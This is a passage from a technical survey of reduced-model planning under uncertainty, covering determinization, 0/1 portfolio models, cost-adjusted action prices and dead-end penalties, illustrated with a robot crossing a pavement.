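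Pineda and Zilberstein call this a strong assumption but consider it confirmed by their experiments. Their racetrack results are more mixed. On a track with 1,367 states, GREEDY-LEARN found a determinization within the tolerance. On a track with 34,897 states, the same determinization cost 19% to 35% more than the optimum. They give the tolerance as 1.05, which probably means an increase of 5%, although the formula in the algorithm would make it 105%. If it means 5%, a model that was nearly optimal on the small track lost most of its advantage on the larger one. Allowing an exception during planning made up for most of the loss.

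### Extending the plan before acting

RFF, which Teichteil-Königsbuch, Kuter and Infantes published in 2010, leaves the determinization unchanged and restores the missing outcomes afterwards. It uses the true probabilities to check which states the plan might reach, and adds plans made with FF until the chance of reaching a state the plan doesn't cover is below its threshold.

A new plan can end at a state that RFF has already solved instead of continuing to the goal. In the version that Pineda and Zilberstein tested, RFF picks 100 solved states and gives them to FF as additional goals. In the pavement example, a plan that starts in the street needs only one action, recovery, to rejoin the old plan on the next segment.

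RFF reduces the danger of stopping to compute in the wrong place, but the pavement robot would still drive fast. RFF also has nothing to extend if the determinization contains no route to the goal, which is why it failed in almost every round of Zenotravel. It can also be slow, and in triangle tireworld it ran out of time on the last three of the ten problems.

RFF's threshold does not distinguish between uncovered states. With a threshold of 0.2, up to one run in five may reach a state the plan does not cover, whether the agent is then on the pavement or in the middle of the street.

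### Using the full model only near danger

A designer may know in advance which states are dangerous. *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy, 2018) points out that a robot may need only a simple model in an open area but a detailed one in a narrow corridor. Earlier methods applied one rule for selecting outcomes to the whole problem. The paper's approach uses several such rules, called a portfolio, and a function called the model selector assigns one to each action in each state.

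The simplest useful portfolio produces a 0/1 reduced model, which keeps either one outcome or all outcomes for each action in each state. If the full problem has a policy that is certain to reach the goal, at least one 0/1 model preserves that certainty, because the full model is itself a 0/1 model.

Finding the best one by brute force is out of the question. On the pavement, each of the twenty combinations of segment and speed could keep the clean crossing, the slide or both, so there are $3^{20}$ possible 0/1 models, about 3.5 billion, for a problem that value iteration solves immediately. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore use an approximate method in their 2019 paper, aimed at the states that are unsafe for replanning:

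1. A person names the features that mark a state as risky.
2. The program creates thirty small sample problems by taking random walks of limited length through the original problem, and solves them with LAO\*, an optimal planner.
3. From these samples, it estimates how likely the agent is to get from a given state to a risky one.
4. Where the estimate is 0.25 or more, the reduced model keeps all outcomes. Everywhere else it keeps only the most likely one.

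The extra outcomes belong in the states that lead to danger. Using the full model in the street would change nothing, because recovery has only one outcome. The planner has to account for the slide while the robot is still on the pavement and can choose its speed.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also considered penalizing the agent for replanning in a risky state. They rejected this because in a model that leaves out the slide, the agent never reaches the street and so never incurs the penalty. The penalty could help only someone comparing many reduced models to see which led to the fewest penalties.

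### The threshold on the pavement

The threshold can fail in the pavement example because the risk estimate may assume more careful driving than the planner then chooses. Suppose the ten street states are the risky ones. If the estimate follows the best policy in the full model, as the use of an optimal planner suggests, the robot drives slowly and has an 18% chance of sliding at some point. That is below the 0.25 threshold, so the 0/1 model leaves out slides everywhere. The planner then chooses high speed, and the robot slides in 65% of crossings.

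If the estimate assumes high speed instead, the chance is at least 0.25 wherever three or more segments remain. The model then includes slides only on the first eight segments, so the robot drives slowly there and fast on the last two. The expected cost is $8\times 5+2\times 11=62$, which is much better than 110 but worse than 50.

A lower threshold would avoid both errors. At 0.02, the model would include slides on all ten segments even if the estimate assumed slow driving. But the designer has no obvious way to know the right threshold in advance, and a lower one makes the model larger. The rule also doesn't depend on how bad a risky state is. If a car can destroy the robot, but the chance is only about 1% even at high speed, that risk alone would never meet a threshold of 0.25, so the rule would not restore the outcome because of it. The list of risky features reflects harm, but the threshold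 again selects outcomes by probability, which caused the original problem.

### Vehicle charging, racing and sailing

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested the method in three domains. In the first, a parked electric car decides every half hour whether to buy electricity, sell it or wait, while its owner's exact return time is uncertain. The state includes the battery's charge, the demand for electricity and its price. If the owner comes back before the car has enough charge, the model adds a large penalty. The tests used four reward functions and 25 representative charging records from an American university campus in 2017, extended to parking times of up to eight hours.

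Acceleration on the racetrack was less reliable than in the earlier experiments, with a 0.2 probability of being off by one unit. In the sailing problems, a boat crosses a grid to a goal in the opposite corner or in the middle. The boat always moves as instructed, but the wind changes at random. The features were the angle between the boat's course and the wind, and whether the boat was moving away from the goal. Entering a "risky" state therefore often meant making an inefficient move, so the counts of such states do not measure accidents.

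The baselines were a most-likely-outcome determinization and a model that keeps two outcomes per action. The table shows simple averages over the problems in each domain. "Unprepared" means the agent entered a risky state without an action for it. The last column shows the planning time saved compared with the full model.

| Domain | Model | Times unprepared | Cost above optimal | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
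| Vehicle charging | one outcome | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| | two outcomes | 8.5 | 35% | 25% |
| | 0/1 | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racetrack | one outcome | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| | two outcomes | 7.0 | 17% | 80% |
| | 0/1 | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
| Sailing | one outcome | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
| | two outcomes | 20.4 | 34% | 67% |
| | 0/1 | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The vehicle charging counts are apparently totals across all 25 records, since one count is almost 20 and eight hours contain only sixteen half-hour steps.

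The 0/1 model had the lowest average cost in all three domains. On individual problems, its cost was between 0.3% and 17% above the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% for the determinization. It also saved nearly as much time as the determinization did on the racetrack and in sailing. On two problems it saved more, probably because the times include replanning and a better-prepared agent replans less often.

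The improvement in preparedness is less consistent. On the racetrack, the average number of cases where the agent was unprepared was only slightly lower with the 0/1 model than with two outcomes everywhere, and it was higher on two of the six tracks. On Square-3, the two-outcome model had no such cases and the 0/1 model had one in every five runs, while on Ring-5 the count rose from 11.58 per run with the two-outcome model to 17.00 with the 0/1 model. The two-outcome model gives the agent some preparation in every state, but the 0/1 model covers only one outcome wherever the estimated danger is below the threshold, so any mistake in the estimate leaves the agent unprepared in that state.

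The 0/1 model still had a lower cost on Ring-5, at 17% above the optimum compared with 30% for the two-outcome model. On another track, Ring-6, the two-outcome model did better, at 6.4% above the optimum compared with 8.3%. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe the 0/1 results as almost optimal in both cost and negative side effects. That is fair for most of the costs, but not for the side effects in one run, where the agent entered risky states unprepared seventeen times.

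The two-outcome results also confirm that adding outcomes does not guarantee a better plan. On four of the sixteen problems that report costs, including two of the four versions of vehicle charging, the two-outcome model's plans had higher costs than the determinization's. On one of the sailing problems, the number of unprepared entries rose from 9.6 to 33.2.

The 0/1 model saved much less planning time in vehicle charging, between 21% and 46%. Even the determinization saved at most 56%, so there was less time to save. One likely reason is that the problem ends after sixteen steps, which limits how many states the full model can reach. In such a case, a designer might do better to keep the full model and accept the longer planning time.

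Saisubramanian and Zilberstein did not compare the 0/1 model with RFF or with a model that allows exceptions. In Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack experiment, allowing one exception kept the cost within 4% of optimal, but that experiment used a different track and had fewer steering errors, so the results do not show which method is better.

### Who says which states are risky?

The main objection to the portfolio method is that a person has to list the risky features before planning starts, and the most dangerous accidents may be ones that nobody foresaw. For any feature missing from the list, the model uses only the most likely outcome. If nobody marks the street as risky, the 0/1 model of the pavement is just the determinization, and the robot drives fast.

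In reply, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose having a program learn the list. The program could generate sample runs and look for features that predict trouble, using regression or a decision stump, which is a rule that tests a single feature. It could also learn from a small number of human demonstrations which states are bad places to stop. They also plan to build a classifier that separates harmful side effects from harmless ones. These methods are still plans in the 2019 paper, and all its reported results use features that people chose.

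Learning would help only with dangers that occur in the samples, so it would miss the rarest ones, as sampling planners do. A decision stump would also struggle with danger that depends on a combination of features. Stopping in the street may be safe when no car is coming, and an approaching car may be harmless to a robot on the pavement, so a rule would have to test both the robot's position and the traffic.

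More recent work tries to calculate when a simplified plan is good enough, so that nobody has to list the risky states. The cost limits from Barenboim and Indelman do this when the probabilities are known. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) deals with agents that normally replan after every action. While the agent carries out one action, the method calculates bounds on the value of continuing with the existing plan for each observation the agent might make later. A robot in the street could then skip replanning and act as soon as an observation arrived, if continuing with its plan met the guarantee. However, the bounds concern the plan's value, and the robot would still have to stop and compute whenever they were too loose.

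A designer who keeps restoring outcomes until a bound certifies the plan may restore some that the planner does not need, because the bound can be too loose. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tested Hansen's bound on how far a policy for a stochastic shortest path problem can be from optimal. At realistic slip probabilities, the bound was too wide to be useful, even though the best determinization had zero regret.

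## Charging actions for the outcomes left out

A designer can raise the cost of driving fast instead of restoring the slide to the model. If each segment cost 11 at high speed instead of 1, and 5 at low speed instead of 3, the planner would choose low speed even though its model contained no slides. The model would stay as small as a determinization, and only its action costs would change.

### The exact adjustment

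Saisubramanian and colleagues define a cost-adjusted reduced model, which keeps the reduced transition function $T'$ but gives each action the cost

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in P(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected cost, under the full model, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The sum is the average optimal cost-to-go over the outcomes the reduced model keeps.

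For high speed on segment $i$, $Q^*$ is $1 + 0.1 \times 100 + V^*(i+1)$. The only kept outcome is the next segment, so subtracting $V^*(i+1)$ leaves 11. The same calculation gives 5 for low speed. The planner therefore drives slowly on all ten segments and correctly predicts a cost of 50. The model also gives the correct cost for driving fast throughout, which is 110.

To see why this works in general, put the new costs into the reduced model's Bellman equation and try $V^*$ as the solution:

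$$\min_a\Big[C'(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big] = \min_a Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s).$$

The two sums cancel, and the last step is the full model's Bellman equation. The full model's optimal cost-to-go therefore also solves the reduced model, and the same actions achieve the minimum in both models. Each action's cost increases by the probability of its dropped outcomes times the extra cost-to-go they bring. This increase is the per-step error in the optimism gap formula, calculated with $V^*$.

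Saisubramanian and colleagues add the condition that the goal must stay reachable. The best policy itself must still reach the goal after the reduction; it is not enough that some other route survives. Suppose that each attempt to board in Zeno Travel costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/20, and that the designer keeps only the failure. Each attempt then leaves the agent in the same state, so the adjusted cost is $V^* - V^* = 0$. Even if the passengers could charter a second aircraft at great expense, trying to board forever would cost nothing in the model and would look better than chartering.

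Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula in control engineering and state the condition in this stricter way. They study model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Their theorem covers any inaccurate model, including a deterministic model of a stochastic system, provided the optimal cost-to-go is finite along the runs that the model predicts for the best policy. If the plan has no fixed end and no discounting, the cost-to-go must also fall to zero along those runs.

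The adjusted model correctly predicts the expected cost of the best policy, but not necessarily of other policies. Suppose a robot can leave a room by a sure route that costs 1.5, or try a sticky door that opens half the time and costs 1 per attempt. Trying the door until it opens costs 2 on average. The door's adjusted cost is only $1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$, because $Q^*$ is calculated as if the robot switches to the sure route after one failure. A planner such as FF, which does not guarantee the lowest-cost plan, could therefore underestimate the cost of the plan it finds.

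### What the new prices do not fix

The main difficulty is that the formula requires $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which the reduction was meant to avoid computing. A designer who had $Q^*$ could pick the action with the lowest value in each state and would not need a reduced model. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (2022) acknowledges the same problem in control. The exact adjustment is useful mainly as a target for approximations.

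Prices can also turn negative when the dropped outcomes were the good ones. If the model keeps only the slide at high speed, the adjusted price is $11 - 100 = -89$. Recovery then costs 100, so the segment still costs 11 in total, but standard search methods such as A\* assume that no action has a negative cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the condition for avoiding this: for every action,

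$$Q^*(s,a) \ge \sum_{s' \in P(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s').$$

They also warn that the adjustment may create loops with a negative total cost, which a planner could repeat forever to keep lowering its cost. This cannot happen with exact values. The $V^*$ terms cancel around a loop, as they do in Gros and Zanon's proof, leaving the sum of $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ over the actions taken. None of these terms is negative, because no action is better than the best one. With estimated values, the $V^*$ terms may not cancel, so a designer who uses them has to check for such loops.

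Even with perfect prices, the robot has no action ready when it slides, so it has to stop in the street and replan. It slides less often because it drives slowly, but the ten street states are still negative side effects as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define them. The prices also leave out the danger of stopping there, because $Q^*$ describes an agent that follows a full policy and never replans. If each pause in the street cost a further 50 on average, the designer would have to raise the prices to 16 and 6 to keep the forecast accurate.

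The adjusted costs correct only the average. In the adjusted model, every slow crossing costs exactly 50, so the predicted tail cost for the worst 5% of runs is also 50, but the actual figure is about 164. An operator could not use this model to decide how much money to set aside for a bad day.

### Learning the prices from small problems

To avoid solving the full problem, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose an approximately cost-adjusted model:

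1. Choose features of a state that strongly affect the costs of actions.
2. Generate small sample problems and solve them exactly.
3. Calculate the exact adjusted costs in the samples.
4. Learn a function that gives the cost of an action from the state's features, and use it in the large problem.

On the pavement, a sample with a single segment would be enough. It gives costs of 11 and 5, which are right for a pavement of any length because a slide costs the same everywhere. If a robot that slid had to return to the start, the cost of driving fast would rise with every segment already crossed. A sample of three segments contains no information about the tenth, so the learned function would have to extrapolate, and it could not represent the increase at all unless its features included distance from the start.

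Saisubramanian and colleagues tested learned cost adjustments on the sailing problems, adding them to a most-likely-outcome determinization and to a 0/1 model. They averaged the results over 100 trials and included replanning in the planning times. Their three-page paper shows the results only as charts of cost and time saved. They conclude that the 0/1 model with learned adjustments was almost optimal on most problems and kept the time savings. They mention similar results in several other domains but don't report them.

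This is encouraging but thin evidence for the adjusted costs themselves, because the combination that the paper singles out also restores outcomes. In the 2019 sailing tests, the 0/1 model without adjusted costs already came within about 4% of the optimal cost on average, which left little room for improvement.

Gros and Zanon learn the adjusted costs from the real system instead. They start with the ordinary costs and use reinforcement learning to change them so that the controller performs better. This requires no solved samples, but high-cost outcomes have to occur in the real system before the adjusted costs can reflect them. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria* adds that the chosen form of the cost function may not be able to represent the exact adjusted costs, in which case adjusting the model as well can help.

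### A price for trying again

In one common case the designer can calculate a good price without solving anything. If a failed action leaves the agent where it was, the only consequence is another attempt. Let $p$ be the probability of success, $c$ the cost of a successful attempt and $c'$ the cost of a failed one, including any recovery. The expected cost until the action succeeds is

$$\hat c = c + c'\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

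A deterministic planner that uses these adjusted costs finds an optimal policy if every failure has this form. The method is called self-loop determinization, and Pineda and Zilberstein trace it to HMDPP, a planner from 2008. For boarding in Zeno Travel, where $p = 1/20$ and each attempt costs 1, the adjusted cost is 20, so the planner keeps only the successful outcome and still forecasts the expected delay correctly.

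Garrett, Paxton and colleagues (2019) use this cost in *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* for a robot that searches a kitchen. Looking for an object costs more when the robot is less likely to see it, for instance because another object may be in the way. They use upper bounds on the costs and a lower bound on the probability, so the results should be overestimates, the opposite of the usual optimism.

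The pavement example does not quite fit this method, because a slide takes the robot forward to the next segment rather than back to the same one. Treating the slide as a failed attempt gives costs of about 12.2 and 5.1, which are slightly too high but in the right order. The method fails when recovery is impossible. For example, a car with a flat tyre and no spare cannot try again, so $c'$ has no finite value.

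### A price on improbability

A designer can also penalize unlikely outcomes in all-outcomes determinization, as Curtis and colleagues do in TAMPURA with a cost based on $-\log p$. This penalty depends on how likely an outcome is, not on what happens if it fails to occur. In the pavement example, the penalty favours low speed whether recovery costs 100 or 1, although high speed is better whenever recovery costs less than 25.

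A designer could add the charge to the ordinary costs with a weight $w$, so that a segment costs $1 - w\log 0.9$ at high speed and $3 - w\log 0.98$ at low speed. With $w = 100$, these costs are 11.5 and 5.0, which nearly match the exact costs because $-\log p$ is close to $1-p$ when $p$ is near 1, making the charge roughly $w$ times the probability of failure. But this works only because $w$ equals the cost of a slide. A single weight treats every failure as equally bad, so no value of $w$ would be right for both actions if one risked a scratch and the other a collision.

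Planning with probabilities did better than planning with this charge in two more of Curtis and colleagues' tasks. The average rewards were 0.52 versus 0.24 when the robot had to hit a puck with unknown friction into a target area, and 0.81 versus 0.56 when it had to carry blocks while gradually losing track of its own position. The difference was small, 0.87 versus 0.78, when it had to sort objects that it could not identify reliably. On small grids where some cells could trap the agent permanently, the weighted planner did worse than TAMPURA even with the true probabilities, so its weakness comes from the kind of charge and not just from poor estimates.

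### A cap on the cost of dead ends

The exact adjustment fails if a car can destroy the robot and destruction has infinite cost, because $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are then both infinite and their difference is undefined. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) warns more generally that the correction is unreliable where the optimal cost-to-go is discontinuous or undefined. A designer therefore has to assign a finite cost to dead ends first. If that cost is 50,000 and one slide in a hundred is fatal, the adjusted costs on the last segment are 60.9 at high speed and 15.0 at low speed.

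In the version by Kolobov and colleagues, where the agent may give up at a cost of $D$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

This is an ordinary SSP with one extra action that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal, so standard planners can solve it. The size of $D$ determines how much risk the agent accepts. In one example from the paper, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal or a dead end with equal probability, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. When $D$ is 4, both have an expected cost of 3. The agent takes the risky action if $D is lower and the safe one if it is higher. If $D$ is too low, the agent may give up before it starts. With $D = 40$, the robot on the original pavement would do this, because the best policy there costs 50.

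Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind has a finite threshold for $D$ above which the best policies are those that maximise the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but think it is easy to guess a large enough value. In their tests on exploding blocks and a driving problem, $D = 500$ was always enough, and solving the capped problem was at least ten times faster than maximising the probability directly.

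A value of $D$ that works in one problem can be too low in another. Suppose that recovery from a slide costs only 20 and one slide in a hundred is fatal. With $D = 500$, the best policy is to drive fast on all ten segments. The robot drives slowly throughout only if $D$ is above about 550.

A cap also has no effect on a dead end that the model leaves out. The designer must either keep the fatal outcome in the model or include its capped cost in the cost of each action that risks it.

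### A price for leaving the planned region

*Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, 1995) attaches a penalty to leaving the reduced model. Its planner works with a limited set of states, called the envelope, and represents everything outside it by a single state, OUT. An action that might take the agent outside the envelope leads to OUT with the total probability of those outcomes, so the planner can account for how likely the agent is to leave.

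Dean and colleagues suggest setting the cost of OUT to the estimated cost-to-go from the state where the agent would land, plus an allowance for replanning time. On the pavement, an accurate estimate would be $100 + V^*(i+1)$, which leads to the right choice of speed. A flat charge is easier but distorts the choice of speed on long journeys, because a run that ends in OUT also avoids the cost of the remaining segments. With a flat charge of 100, the robot would drive slowly on a ten-segment pavement but fast over the first two segments of a twenty-segment one.

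A flat charge also makes all exits equally bad. In *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (1993), an earlier version of the work, a simulated robot crosses an office floor with 166 locations and four headings, or 664 states. It has to pass a stairwell from which it can never escape. The charge for leaving the envelope was 4,000 steps. While the stairwell was outside the envelope, falling down the stairs carried the same charge as slipping onto a harmless patch of floor, and the planner chose the shortest path beside it. After adding the stairwell to the envelope, the planner chose a route that avoided it. Under the robot's reward function, being stuck there is equivalent to losing about a million steps, 250 times the flat charge.

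Dean and colleagues note that a planner that removes improbable states to save time can also remove the reason for avoiding a hazard. A good policy avoids a stairwell, so the robot rarely reaches it, and the planner would then delete it. They therefore want to remove only states that the robot has already passed, which they identify as unlikely states with a worse value than the current one. A stairwell also fits that description, so the test as stated would not prevent its removal.

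### When new prices are enough

Adjusting the penalties on actions is enough when the agent can safely stop to compute after a dropped outcome occurs, the extra loss is finite and predictable, and the designer cares about the average. Repeated attempts at boarding are the clearest case. The original pavement example also qualifies if the robot replans quickly enough that pausing in the street adds no danger. Its model then makes the correct forecast with only one outcome per action, and the robot chooses the right speed.

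If the pause is dangerous, the designer has to put the slide back into the model, because a penalty cannot give the robot the action it needs when it reaches the street. The designer must also restore outcomes when the goal is unreachable without them, or when the task limits the tail cost or the probability of failure. The problem is harder when the cost of an outcome depends on circumstances that the penalty ignores. If the street is empty at night and busy in the morning, a single penalty for each speed will be wrong at both times. The designer can add the time of day to the features, or keep the slide in the model during busy hours and use a penalty the rest of the time.
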